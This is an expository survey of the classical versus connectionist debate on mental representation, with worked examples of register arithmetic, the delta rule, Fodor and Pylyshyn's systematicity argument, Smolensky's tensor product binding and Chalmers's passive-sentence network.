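# The classical and connectionist accounts of how brains and neural networks represent and compute

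## What do the two sides mean by computing and representing?

The classical and connectionist accounts are rival theories of how a mind computes. Classical theorists think it computes much as a digital computer does, by applying rules to structured symbols and storing values in memory for later steps to use. Connectionists think it computes by passing activity through a network of simple units, and learns by changing the strengths of the connections between them. The debate took its present form in the 1980s. It was first about human and animal minds, and now also includes artificial neural networks, the technology behind today's language models.

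Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the best-known attack on connectionism, puts the classical and connectionist camps on the same side of an older dispute, against theorists who think psychology can do without representations. *Vision* (1982), by the vision scientist David Marr, defines a representation as a formal system for making certain information explicit, together with a specification of how the system does this. For example, the numerals 37, 100101 and XXXVII all describe the same number, but the first makes explicit how it breaks down into powers of ten, and the second how it breaks down into powers of two. The format matters because it makes some operations easy and others hard. Multiplication, for instance, is hard in Roman numerals. A theory of mental representation therefore needs an account of the format as well as the content, and the two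 camps disagree about the format.

### Adding two remembered numbers on a classical machine

Suppose a machine stored the numbers 7 and 5 earlier and must now add them. Its memory is a row of cells, each with a numbered address. Cell 40 holds 7 and cell 41 holds 5. The processor, which does the arithmetic, can operate only on the contents of two small working stores, registers A and B. The machine therefore has to copy the numbers from memory into the registers, add them and write the result back to memory.

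| Step | Operation | Register A | Register B | Cell 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetch the contents of cell 40 into A | 7 | empty | empty |
| 2 | Fetch the contents of cell 41 into B | 7 | 5 | empty |
| 3 | Add B to A | 12 | 5 | empty |
| 4 | Store the contents of A in cell 42 | 12 | 5 | 12 |

Step 3 works on the shapes of the numerals. In binary, 7 is 0111 and 5 is 0101. The adding circuit starts at the right-hand column, where two 1s give 0 and a carry of 1, and moves left until it has 1100, which is 12. It would produce the same carries whether the numbers counted apples or miles. This is what classical theorists mean by a rule that acts on symbols according to their form. The carrying rule is built into the wiring and isn't stored in any cell. Fodor and Pylyshyn likewise say that a classical mind may follow rules that it doesn't explicitly represent.

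The pattern 0111 in cell 40 is a symbol. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), Newell and Simon define symbols as physical patterns that can occur as parts of larger expressions. They say an expression designates a thing if it lets the system affect that thing or behave in ways that depend on it. In *Learning and Representation* (2008), the psychologist C. R. Gallistel distinguishes symbols from signals. Signals, such as the pulses that run from cell 40 to register A, carry information from one place to another, while symbols, such as the pattern in the cell, carry information forward in time.

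A programmer would write the whole procedure as z = x + y. Here x is a variable, a name for whatever cell 40 contains, and the machine binds x to a value by putting that value in the cell. If cell 40 holds 9 instead of 7, the same instructions yield 14. A pointer is a stored value that is itself an address. For example, if cell 50 holds the number 40, an instruction to fetch the value at the address in cell 50 returns 7. Changing the 40 to 41 makes the same instruction return 5. All of this requires a read-write memory, where one computation can store a value and a later one can fetch it.

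Nobody thinks the brain has numbered cells exactly like these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Computational Theory of Mind* lists serial operation, determinism, unlimited memory and even programmability as features of a computer that a classical theorist can give up. Fodor and Pylyshyn also give up the central executive, and require only that representations have parts with their own meanings and that processes respond to how those parts are combined.

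### The same sum in a network

A unit in a connectionist network does one simple thing. It multiplies each incoming activation by the weight of the connection it arrives on, adds up the products, adds a constant of its own, and passes the total through a function:

y = f(Σ wᵢxᵢ + b)

The xᵢ are the activations of the units that feed it, the wᵢ are the weights, b is the bias and y is the unit's own activation. The function f varies with the network and may be a threshold, which gives 1 if the total exceeds zero and 0 otherwise, or a smooth S-shaped curve. For addition, f can leave the total unchanged.

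Suppose an output unit has two inputs, 0.7 and 0.5, and the right answer is 1.2, with all numbers divided by ten to keep them small. Before training, its weights are 0.6 and 0.8 and its bias is 0.1. The unit computes 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.92, which is 0.28 too low.

Learning changes the weights to shrink that error. The simplest error-correcting method is the delta rule, which Thomas and McClelland, in *Connectionist Models of Cognition*, present as a variant of an older rule for strengthening connections between units that are active together. With target t and a learning rate η that sets the size of the steps, each weight changes by

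Δwᵢ = η(t − y)xᵢ

With η = 0.5, the first weight rises by 0.5 × 0.28 × 0.7 = 0.098 and the second by 0.07. The bias, which behaves like a weight on an input fixed at 1, rises by 0.14. The new values are 0.698, 0.87 and 0.24, and the same inputs now give about 1.16. With training on many different pairs, both weights approach 1 and the bias approaches 0. At those values, the unit adds any pair correctly, including pairs not used in training.

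Larger networks have hidden units between input and output, and nobody supplies a target for these units. Backpropagation handles this by working backwards from the output error to find how much a small change in each weight would alter that error, then moving every weight in the direction that reduces it. It is unclear whether brains do anything similar. The textbook version needs connections that can switch between exciting and inhibiting, which real synapses do not do, although some researchers have proposed more realistic approximations.

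The task was to add two remembered numbers, but this network doesn't remember them. Somebody had to set its inputs to 0.7 and 0.5. Its trained weights hold what it has learned about adding, with no trace of this particular 7. A connectionist can store the 7 in two obvious ways. Connections that loop back can sustain a pattern of activity after the input has gone, or a change of weights can link a cue to the number, so that the cue later brings the number back as an activation. On the classical machine, fetching and storing were separate steps that made up half the work. Gallistel quotes two neuroscientists, Christof Koch and Klaus Hepp, who describe the brain's memory in the second connectionist way, as modifiable connections inside the computing machinery itself, without those separate steps.

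The toy network is also unusual in having one input unit for each number. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call such a scheme local. In a distributed representation, each thing corresponds to a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Three units might have activations of (0.9, 0.1, 0.8) for a dog, (0.8, 0.2, 0.7) for a wolf and (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) for a teapot. Because the dog and wolf patterns are close together, weights that produce the right response to dogs will produce nearly the same response to wolves, so the network generalises without any further rule. But a register that holds 0111 also spreads a number over several elements, so distribution alone cannot distinguish the connectionist account from the classical one. Fodor and Pylyshyn's test is whether the parts of a representation are themselves representations. Each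 1 in 0111 represents a power of two, whereas the individual activations in the dog pattern need not represent anything.

### Two lineages

The classical account begins with Alan Turing, who in 1936 analysed what a person does when calculating with pencil and paper. He described an abstract machine that reads, writes and erases symbols on a tape according to a finite table of instructions, and proved that one such machine can imitate all the others. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon brought the idea into psychology. Their program Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. In 1976 they proposed that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They offered this as an empirical law, comparable to the germ theory of disease, that evidence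 might overturn. The philosopher Jerry Fodor had argued in 1975 that thinking takes place in a language of thought. Mental words for John, loving and Mary combine into a mental sentence, and the same words in another order make a different thought. This flexibility, called systematicity, later became the basis of Fodor and Pylyshyn's main argument against the connectionists.

Connectionism is usually traced back to John Locke. In *An essay concerning human understanding*, Locke describes ideas that chance or custom has joined so firmly that one brings the other with it, as the notes of a familiar tune follow one another in a musician's head. Locke used such associations to explain unreasonable thinking, and left the proper connection of ideas to reason. David Hume made association a general principle of thought, and Ivan Pavlov and Edward Thorndike studied it in the laboratory. The Stanford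 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Associationist Theories of Thought* follows this history to the present. In 1949 Donald Hebb suggested a possible physical basis for association, proposing that when one neuron repeatedly helps to fire another, some change in the cells makes it better at doing so. Brown (2020), in *Donald O. Hebb and the Organization of Behavior*, traces the idea to Hebb's master's thesis, seventeen years earlier. Frank Rosenblatt's learning rule for two-layer networks followed in 1958, and in 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed how little such networks could compute. Connectionism revived in 1986, when David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their colleagues published *Parallel Distributed Processing*, two volumes of models and arguments, and backpropagation made networks with hidden units trainable.

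Connectionists took the idea of modifiable links from associationism, the view that learning consists in forming and strengthening links between ideas, stimuli or responses. But connectionist links join units that may represent nothing by themselves, and a network of these units can do things that the associationist David Hume never had in mind, such as running a classical program. The classical and connectionist accounts also share a source in the work of Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who showed in 1943 that networks of idealised neurons can carry out logical operations. Their paper influenced both the design of digital computers and the later study of neural networks.

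### Marr's three levels

Marr used a supermarket cash register to explain how such different descriptions can fit one device. The top level, the computational theory, states what the device computes and why. The register adds because shoppers expect the order of the goods to make no difference to the total and a returned item to cancel its price. The middle level specifies a representation and an algorithm, for example decimal numerals and carrying from right to left. The bottom level is the hardware that carries out the algorithm, which in the register is wires and transistors. A child may follow the same algorithm by hand with pencil and paper.

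"The brain is a network" is, on its face, a claim about hardware, while "the mind runs on symbols" is a claim about representation and algorithm. They can both be true, as an adding circuit made of threshold units shows. Let p and q be the two binary digits in a column and c the carry from the right. One unit fires if p + q + c − 1.5 exceeds zero, and its output is the new carry, d. A second fires if p + q + c − 2d − 0.5 exceeds zero, and its output is the digit to write. Eight such units, two for each column, add 0111 and 0101 by the schoolbook method. They form a neural network that carries out a classical algorithm. *Challenging neuroscience to explain cognition* (2010), a review of a book by Gallistel and Adam King, accordingly counts digital computers as one very specialised kind of neural network.

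Connectionists disagree about how networks relate to symbolic computation. Implementationists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them, following Steven Pinker and Alan Prince, expect networks to explain how the brain runs symbolic computations. Eliminativists expect networks to replace the symbolic description, so only they directly contradict the classical account.

However, reconciling the levels requires a condition that Fodor and Pylyshyn insist on. The parts of a mental symbol must correspond to physical parts of brain states, and those physical parts must cause the behaviour. It is not enough that an observer could describe the system as if it used symbols. The trained adding unit and the eight-unit circuit both compute sums, but only the circuit carries digits. This difference can show in their mistakes. Someone who forgets a carry adds 27 and 15 and gets 32, whereas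 a unit whose two weights have settled at 0.99 gets about 41.6. Marr thought that the way performance breaks down was often a better guide to the algorithm than recordings from neurons.

### Three questions that come apart

Fodor and Pylyshyn ask whether thought has symbolic structure, which is a question about the form of representations. They want to know whether the state that stands for "John loves Mary" contains parts for John, loving and Mary, and whether mental processes respond to how those parts are arranged.

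Computation could need a read-write memory without that memory containing anything like a sentence. Gallistel's example is an animal that keeps track of its position by adding each new displacement to the sum of the earlier ones. The animal would need to store only two numbers, provided that they last until the next step and that it can update them. Someone could therefore agree with Gallistel and King that brains must have such a memory and still reject the language of thought.

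Engineers have built read-write memories out of magnetic rings and out of charge on capacitors, and the same program can run on either. The candidates for the brain's memory include synapses, sustained firing and molecules inside neurons, and Gallistel admits that nobody knows what form the brain's symbols take, if it has any. In principle, a synapse could serve as a memory cell if the brain had some way to write to it and read from it. But in *The neurobiological bases for the computational theory of mind* (2018), Gallistel grants that if memory consists of lasting changes to synapses, Fodor's critics are right that neurobiology offers no evidence of physical symbols. That conclusion needs a separate argument that synapses cannot store symbols. A molecular account of memory would also need an argument that neurons can write to the molecules and read from them quickly enough to guide behaviour.

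## Why did Fodor and Pylyshyn say that neural networks cannot explain structured thought?

Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that this is not a coincidence, and that classical theories can explain it but connectionist theories cannot. On the classical account, both thoughts consist of the same parts, put together by the same rule, so a mind that can form one can form the other. But if each thought is a separate node in a network, a mind could have either without the other. By a node they meant either a single unit or a pattern over many units, because they intended the argument to cover distributed representations as well as local ones.

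### The features of thought that need explaining

Fodor and Pylyshyn begin with productivity, the capacity to understand and produce an unlimited number of sentences or thoughts. Nobody has understood more than a finite number, but a speaker who gets lost in a long sentence often does better with more time or with pencil and paper. This suggests that the limit comes from memory and attention rather than knowledge of the language. A finite mind can have an unlimited repertoire if it builds complex representations from simpler ones, using rules that can be reapplied to their own results. A classical machine can also be given more memory, such as a longer tape, without changing its rules, whereas adding units to a network changes its connections and therefore what it computes.

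The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland doubted that people have any such capacity, citing how hard it is to follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that other sentences with repeated embedding are easy, such as those in "The House That Jack Built", where each animal is described by what it did to the next. But they didn't want their case to rest on an idealisation that their opponents rejected, so they set productivity aside.

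Language is systematic, meaning that native speakers who can say one sentence can also say others closely related to it. This doesn't require an infinite capacity. Native speakers who know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat also know how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, but someone who learned English from a phrase book might know only the first sentence. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that if understanding a sentence involves thinking the thought it expresses, thought must be systematic too. They extended the claim to animals without language. They thought it would be very odd if an animal could learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, but could never learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger. They cited no experiments on this, and said only that they were "prepared to bet".

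Compositionality concerns the meanings of these related thoughts. "Loves" has to mean the same in "John loves Mary" as in "Mary loves John", or understanding one would be no help with the other. Idioms are the exception, since knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean doesn't tell anyone what "kicked the bucket" means. The connectionist Paul Smolensky suggested that a concept's representation changes with its context, so that its meanings in different contexts have only a family resemblance. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that if turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, it follows that turtles are slower than Ferraris. This inference is valid only if "slower than" names the same relation throughout, or if someone can say what kind of similarity between relations would keep it valid.

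The ability to draw one inference also comes with the ability to draw similar ones. A person who can infer P from "P and Q" can infer it from "P and Q and R" as well. A classical machine makes both inferences with one operation, which detaches a part from a conjunction. In the kind of network Fodor and Pylyshyn describe, each premise has its own node and its own connection to the node for P, and any of these connections could be missing. A mind built this way could therefore draw the inference from premises with three or five parts but not from those with two or four.

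### A language with only four sentences

In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) isolate the point using a tiny language with two names, a and b, one relation, R, and four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. If a is Ann, b is Bill and R is "loves", then aRb means that Ann loves Bill and bRa means that Bill loves Ann. Suppose that every mind examined so far has all four sentences.

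The easiest way to build such a mind is to give it a list of four unstructured symbols, one for each sentence. Aizawa (2020), in *Some theoretical and empirical background to Fodor's systematicity arguments*, uses the four card suits as symbols. A mind with ♥ for aRb, ♣ for bRa and the other two suits for the remaining sentences can express everything the language can, and for so small a language a list is probably the most efficient design. But such a mind could lose ♥ and still keep ♣. Keeping or dropping each of the four symbols gives sixteen possible minds, and eight of them can express aRb or bRa but not both. If minds were lists, we would have no explanation for why nobody ever meets one of those eight.

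Now suppose that the minds have the symbols a, b and R, and a rule that any name may stand on either side of R. A mind could lack some of these things, but the gaps would fall in a pattern:

| What the mind lacks | Sentences it still has |
|---|---|
| Nothing | aRa, aRb, bRa, bRb |
| The name a | bRb |
| The name b | aRa |
| Both names, R or the rule | None |

Only four of the sixteen combinations are possible, and in each of them aRb and bRa are present or absent together. When a mind with the rule learns a third name, c, it gains five sentences at once, while a mind with a list needs five new entries. Aizawa adds that the shared parts also explain, without any further assumption, why the thoughts that come together are about the same individuals and the same relation.

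The list and the rule produce the same behaviour in a mind that has all four sentences, so a network that behaves systematically is not enough to answer the argument. Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that an engineer could build networks that have an aRb node only if they have a bRa node. But this would be the engineer's policy, and a connectionist would still have to explain "how nature contrives to produce only systematic minds". In 1990 Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin added that an engineer would be equally free to tie aRb to some unrelated thought, zSq. Goodale and Mascarenhas make a similar objection to a network that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained in 2023 and presented as an answer to the challenge. They argue that even perfect generalisation would not explain why minds without this ability don't exist.

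### The implementation dilemma

A connectionist could respond by giving the network's representations parts and making its processes depend on how those parts are arranged. Fodor and Pylyshyn have no objection to this, since a network can implement a Turing machine, but they would then count the mind as classical and the network as its hardware. In *Systematicity redux*, McLaughlin (2009) describes the resulting dilemma for connectionists, who lack an adequate theory of how the mind is organised if they cannot explain systematicity, but offer no alternative to the language of thought if they explain systematicity by implementing one.

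Fodor and Pylyshyn considered two responses a connectionist might give. The first was to accept structured representations but hold that association alone leads from one to the next. They thought this would leave the structure unused, because the strength of an association depends on how often two things have occurred together, not on their structure. The second was to say that connectionism explains only part of the mind, perhaps the part that draws statistical inferences. They thought this was probably right, but that the part was small.

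### How good is the inference?

The argument is an inference to the best explanation, and Antony (1991) judged it invalid in *Fodor and Pylyshyn on connectionism*. Such an inference depends on which rival explanations it compares. Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote that no other explanation of systematicity seemed to be available, but training networks with hidden units had been common for only about two years.

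Classicists can reply that scientists often have to choose between theories that fit the same facts. Aizawa finds such a choice in Noam Chomsky's early work on grammar. Chomsky granted that if English sentences had a maximum length, a grammar could list them all, but he thought that grammar would be too complex to be interesting. Phillips (2007), in *Kenneth Aizawa, The Systematicity Arguments, Studies in Brain and Mind*, describes an example from astronomy. Planets sometimes appear to move backwards across the sky. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre had to add extra circles to explain this, but it follows directly if the Earth and the planets all go round the Sun. These examples are good reasons to prefer a grammar to a list, but they cannot show that grammars and lists are the only candidates. The argument is therefore better support for ranking the theories available in 1988 than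 for concluding that the mind is not a connectionist network.

### Networks that already had structure

Antony also thought that calling the two theories incompatible begs the question. Fodor and Pylyshyn define connectionist theories as those in which the only basic relation between nodes is one node causing activity in another, and they admit that this took "substantial reconstruction" of what connectionists had written. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that connectionists, including Geoffrey Hinton and David Touretzky, had already tried to put structured representations into networks. If so, structure cannot be the two sides' main disagreement.

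Classicists answer that such proposals either fail or implement a classical system. One proposal was to represent the belief that John loves Mary by a set of active features: John-as-agent, loves, and Mary-as-patient. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that such a set doesn't show who loves whom once a belief involves two couples. Suppose one person thinks John loves Mary while Bill hates Sally, and another thinks John hates Mary while Bill loves Sally. Their beliefs activate the same features: John and Bill as agents, Mary and Sally as patients, loves, and hates. More specific features, such as being the agent of a loving of Mary, would separate the two beliefs, but the number of features would then approach the number of sentences. The psychologist George Miller estimated that English has about as many twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe. Touretzky's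 network is an example of the second outcome, because its purpose was to implement the data structures of a conventional programming language. The classicist reply works against the proposals of the time. Smolensky's tensor products and a network by David Chalmers were later attempts to avoid both outcomes.

Chater and Oaksford had a second, stronger objection to the dilemma. They accepted that connectionism is a theory of implementation but denied that this makes it irrelevant to psychology. Suppose a person adds two numbers by repeatedly taking 1 from the second and adding 1 to the first until the second reaches zero. This algorithm works, but it needs a million steps to add a million and a million. Most people can do that sum in under a second, and neurons can carry out only about a hundred steps one after another in that time. Facts about the hardware therefore rule out this algorithm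 as a theory of how people add. Fodor and Pylyshyn had said that the hundred-step limit rules out only the absurd idea that brains implement programs the way electronic computers do, and that nobody knows whether the firing of neurons is the right thing to count. Chater and Oaksford answered that even a limit ten or a hundred times higher would exclude many algorithms.

Some connectionists also thought that the network implementing a set of rules could do some of what the rules were supposed to do. A network trained on the fact that chimpanzees like onions will tend to produce the same answer for gorillas, because it represents the two animals with similar patterns of activity. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that behaviour results from an interaction between symbols and the medium that carries them. They compared the relevance of network models to that of biophysics or quantum mechanics, which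 seems to understate it if the network determines which algorithms are possible and which guesses are easy to make. A connectionist can therefore accept the second half of the dilemma, that networks merely implement a classical system, and still contribute a good deal to psychology, although not the new theory of the mind that many connectionists had hoped for.

### Can classical theorists explain systematicity?

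Aizawa applied the same standard to the classicists. Suppose the rule in the four-sentence language allows only a to stand before R. The mind can then form aRa and aRb but never bRa or bRb. It is still a classical system, because its symbols have parts and its rule responds to form, but it is not systematic. To predict systematicity, a classicist must also assume that any name can fill either position. Phillips gives a parallel example in which networks with an even number of nodes are systematic and networks with an odd number are not. A connectionist could then predict systematic minds by assuming that every brain has an even number of nodes. The prediction would be correct, but there would be no other reason to believe the assumption.

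Robert Hadley, a defender of connectionist models, concluded from this symmetry that both theories explain systematicity, because both entail it when given the right extra assumptions. Aizawa (2003) concluded that neither theory explains it, because arbitrary assumptions don't explain anything.

Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that symbol systems are systematic "by default". The restricted rule has to divide names into two classes, those that can come first and those that cannot, while the unrestricted rule needs only one class. An unsystematic grammar is therefore more complicated, and anyone who proposes one has to explain why a mind would have it. This gives the classicist an advantage over someone who thinks the mind uses lists, since gaps don't make a list more complicated. But to explain why real minds are systematic, the classicist must also assume that evolution or learning favours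 simple grammars, which is not part of the classical theory. A connectionist could also appeal to simplicity, since a network that uses the same code for Bill in both positions has less to learn than one with two separate codes. Fodor and Pylyshyn would presumably say that a reusable code for Bill is already a symbol, and that the network is beginning to implement a classical system.

### How systematic is human thought?

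In *How Limited Systematicity Emerges*, O'Reilly, Petrov and colleagues argue that people are less systematic than classicists claim. Readers take "flies" as a verb in "Time flies like an arrow" and as a noun in "Fruit flies like a banana", although the sentences look alike. In the Wason card task, people choose which cards to turn over to check whether a rule has been broken. They do well when the rule is that only people over 21 may drink, and much worse when the same logical problem is put in abstract terms.

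The fruit flies are the weaker example. Fodor and Pylyshyn distinguish between context that selects one of a word's existing meanings and context that creates a new one. "Chicken" can mean an animal or a food, and "feed the" selects the animal. If "feed the" could create the animal meaning, "feed the veal" would make sense. Similarly, "fruit" and "time" could select between grammatical structures that a classical mind already has.

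The card task is harder to dismiss, because classicists predict that people will perform similarly on problems with similar logical form. Classicists usually reply that people have the competence but that memory, attention or habit prevents them from showing it. O'Reilly and colleagues answer that commercial symbolic programs have few such limitations and have still had trouble with everyday reasoning that people find effortless. The programs' trouble shows that symbols alone don't produce common sense, but not that people lack the competence. People who fail the abstract card task usually understand the rule they were given, so the results weaken the claim about families of inferences much more than the claim that anyone who can think aRb can think bRa.

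Fodor and Pylyshyn conceded that nobody knows exactly how systematic natural languages are. Fodor had written in 1987 that "just a little systematicity" would be enough to be a problem for his opponents, because their theories were compatible with there being none. O'Reilly and colleagues accept that people show some systematicity, for instance when they do algebra or judge the grammar of a nonsense sentence, and that connectionists have not yet fully explained it.

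Other critics, including Antoni Gomila and David Travieso, suggested that thought is systematic only because people learn a systematic language. Aizawa replies that if sentences had reusable parts and thoughts did not, a person might be able to work out the grammar of "Mary loves John" but be unable to think what it means. Each new word would make many new sentences available, so the gap between the sentences a person could parse and the thoughts they could have would keep growing.

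The part of the 1988 argument that survives is that any theory of the mind should explain why such gaps are rare. According to Goodale and Mascarenhas, even Smolensky agreed that systematicity follows almost automatically from symbols but takes considerable ingenuity to get from a network. But the argument doesn't rule out learning as the missing mechanism. If a learning procedure reliably produced networks with both aRb and bRa from many different kinds of experience, and someone could show why, connectionists would have the kind of explanation Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for. Whether it would also be an alternative to the classical theory would depend on whether the networks had learned to represent a, b and R as separate parts.

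## How can a list of numbers hold a structured symbol?

To have separate parts for a, b and R, a network would have to fit them all into one pattern of activity, which is a list of numbers. Adding the parts together doesn't work, because addition ignores order. If every word has its own vector, a list with one number for each unit, then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same sum. The network also has to record which animal is doing the chasing, and this is called the binding problem. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that the problem also arises outside language, since 4 − 7 and 7 − 4 contain the same parts.

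A designer could avoid this by using unrelated vectors for a cat that chases and a cat that is chased, but the network would then have to learn everything about cats twice.

### Multiplying words by roles

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, offered a solution that began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. He gave the roles vectors of their own. To bind a word to a role, the network multiplies each number in the word's vector by each number in the role's vector. The resulting grid of products is the tensor product f ⊗ r, where f is the filler (here, a word) and r is the role. The code for a whole structure is the sum of its grids:

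s = Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ

Suppose cats = (1, 0) and dogs = (0, 1), and the two roles are chaser = (1, 1) and chased = (1, −1). The example leaves out the verb because it is the same in both sentences. A semicolon separates the two rows of each grid.

| Sentence | Chaser ⊗ its role | Chased ⊗ its role | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | [1 1; 0 0] | [0 0; 1 −1] | [1 1; 1 −1] |
| Dogs chase cats | [0 0; 1 1] | [1 −1; 0 0] | [1 −1; 1 1] |

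The sums differ, so the network can tell the sentences apart. It can also recover the words, which Smolensky calls unbinding. To find the chaser in "cats chase dogs", the network multiplies each row of the sum by the role vector (1, 1), entry by entry, and adds the products. The top row gives 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2 and the bottom row gives 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0. Multiplying (1, 1) by itself in the same way gives 2, so the network divides (2, 0) by 2 to get (1, 0), the vector for cats. The same steps with (1, −1) give dogs.

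This was easy because the two roles are orthogonal, meaning that multiplying their matching entries and adding the results gives zero. If the chased role were (1, 0) instead, the grid would be [1 1; 1 0], and multiplying it by the chaser role, (1, 1), would give (2, 1), which is cats with half as much dogs mixed in. To recover cats exactly, the network would need to multiply the grid by (0, 1), which gives 1 with the chaser role and 0 with the chased role.

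Smolensky proved that such a vector exists for every role if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. In the original example, a third role of (2, 0) would break this condition because it is the sum of chaser and chased, and cats in that role would have the same code as cats chasing cats.

Role vectors with N components allow at most N independent roles, but a network can use more if it can tolerate some error. Smolensky calculated that with randomly chosen role vectors of length 1, each extra filler intrudes on the one being recovered with an average strength of about √(2/(π(N − 1))). With 101 components this is 8%, and the intrusions add up to the strength of the right answer after about 13 bindings. This count is pessimistic because some of the errors cancel. A machine with 13 registers stores 13 items without error but cannot store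 a fourteenth.

The ordinary units described earlier only add up weighted inputs, so building these grids requires units that multiply two activations. Once a grid is built, ordinary units can perform many operations on it. Smolensky showed how to encode a tree so that multiplying by a fixed matrix extracts its left or right branch, a basic operation in the programming language LISP. A layer of ordinary units can do this multiplication in one step, whatever words the tree contains.

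### Nested structures and fixed-length codes

A single grid can't reliably store two sentences. The grids for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" add up to [2 0; 2 0], and so do those for "cats chase cats" and "dogs chase dogs". Fodor and Pylyshyn found the same confusion in sets of active features. To avoid it, the network can treat each sentence's grid as a filler and bind it to a further role, such as first clause or second clause. But every level of nesting multiplies the size of the code. If words have 100 components and roles have 10, a simple sentence takes 1,000 numbers, a sentence inside a sentence takes 10,000, and one more level takes 100,000.

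Vector symbolic architectures are a family of schemes that keep the code the same length however deep the structure goes. One of them, which Tony Plate developed in the 1990s, replaces the tensor product with circular convolution:

zₖ = Σⱼ fⱼrₖ₋ⱼ

Here positions below zero count back from the end of the vector. The formula adds up the products in the grid along its diagonals, wrapping round at the edges, so that n × n products become n numbers. In the small example, "cats chase dogs" becomes (0, 2) and "dogs chase cats" becomes (2, 0). The two vectors still differ, but only in what they record about the animal being chased, because cats as chaser and dogs as chaser both become (1, 1).

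With hundreds of randomly chosen components, such a complete loss is very unlikely. *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (Chuma, Otsuka and Sato, 2026) explains that unbinding instead returns the right filler plus some noise, which grows with the number and depth of the bindings. The network therefore needs a clean-up memory, which stores all the known fillers and returns the one closest to the noisy answer. Chuma and colleagues advocate a rival scheme, and one of them works for a company that sells hardware based on it. Their scheme binds two strings of binary digits by shifting one and marking where it differs from the other, which can be undone exactly. But a fixed number of digits has only a finite number of patterns, so no scheme of this kind can give every possible structure its own code. This limit may not matter much in a theory of human cognition, because people also lose track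 of deeply nested sentences.

### Are the parts really there?

Writing "cats chase dogs" includes writing "cats", but neither (1, 0) nor (0, 1) appears in any row or column of the grid [1 1; 1 −1]. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, Fodor and McLaughlin (1991, first published 1990) thought that this was fatal to Smolensky's proposal. They stipulated that one expression is a classical constituent of another only if it physically occurs whenever the other does. The parts of a tensor product fail this test, so, they argued, the parts aren't there to cause anything. If the network nevertheless responded to the structure of the sentence, they wrote, "that's a miracle". The philosopher Murat Aydede (1997), who quotes the passage, could find no other argument for the claim in their paper, and concludes in *Language of Thought* that they took it to be obvious.

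They also objected that a vector has no unique set of parts. The grid for "cats chase dogs" is also the sum of (1, 1) ⊗ (1, 0) and (1, −1) ⊗ (0, 1), in which neither the vector for cats nor the vector for dogs appears. Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, answers that "Jack loves Jill" can also be cut into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". A classical machine finds the right cuts because its builders designed it to look for spaces. Similarly, a tensor product network finds the right fillers because its builders gave it particular role vectors. This seems to answer the objection about uniqueness, but not the one about causes.

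Smolensky replied that the same state has two correct descriptions. In a 1992 paper on grammar, he described mental representations as patterns of activity at a lower level and as symbolic structures at a higher one. The causes operate at the lower level. The higher-level description explains why the network's behaviour fits the structure of the sentence, even though no unit stands for the subject or the verb.

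Smolensky also denied that this makes the network mere hardware for a classical program. When a classical machine works properly, its program describes completely and exactly what happens to the symbols. In a network whose units respond nonlinearly, only the equations for the units are exact, and symbolic rules may be approximations. Fodor and McLaughlin replied that chemistry remains legitimate even though quantum mechanics is more precise. Guarini points out that this doesn't answer the argument, because the symbolic account of Smolensky's network would be incomplete even if every unit worked perfectly.

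Neither side persuaded the other. In *On being systematically connectionist*, Niklasson and van Gelder (1994) wrote that they knew of no major classicist who had conceded in print that connectionists had explained systematicity in a non-classical way. Fodor (1997) subtitled *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* "Why Smolensky's solution still doesn't work".

### Chalmers's experiment with passive sentences

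Smolensky's networks can always unbind a word before processing it. A classicist could therefore say that the vector only stores the parts, and that the computation that matters starts after they are extracted. David Chalmers designed an experiment to show that a network can respond to the structure of a sentence without first taking it apart. In *Connectionism and compositionality* (1993), he presents the result as a counterexample to Fodor and McLaughlin's claim that such processing needs explicit parts.

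Chalmers used sentences of the form "John loves Michael" and "Michael is loved by John". Five choices for each name and for the verb gave 125 active sentences and 125 passive ones. He compressed them with a recursive auto-associative memory, a kind of network that Jordan Pollack had invented. It had 39 input units, 13 hidden units and 39 output units, and it learned to reproduce its input as its output. Each word was a pattern over 13 units, so three words filled the input. The hidden units compressed the three words into 13 numbers, and the output units rebuilt the words from those numbers. For sentences with phrases inside them, the compressed code of a phrase was fed back into the input in place of a word. After training, the network could compress and reconstruct all 250 sentences.

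A second network, with 13 units in each of its three layers, then learned to turn the code for an active sentence directly into the code for its passive. Chalmers trained it on 75 pairs and tested it on the remaining 50. All 50 of its outputs unpacked into the correct passive sentence. Turning passives into actives also worked every time.

A network that had only memorised 75 pairs could not have done this. But the test was fairly easy. The compressing network had already learned all 250 sentences, so only the second network was tested on anything new, and it had been trained on 60% of the possible pairs. That many pairs almost certainly included every name in every position. Chalmers grants that people don't need that much exposure, and says he was not modelling how they learn.

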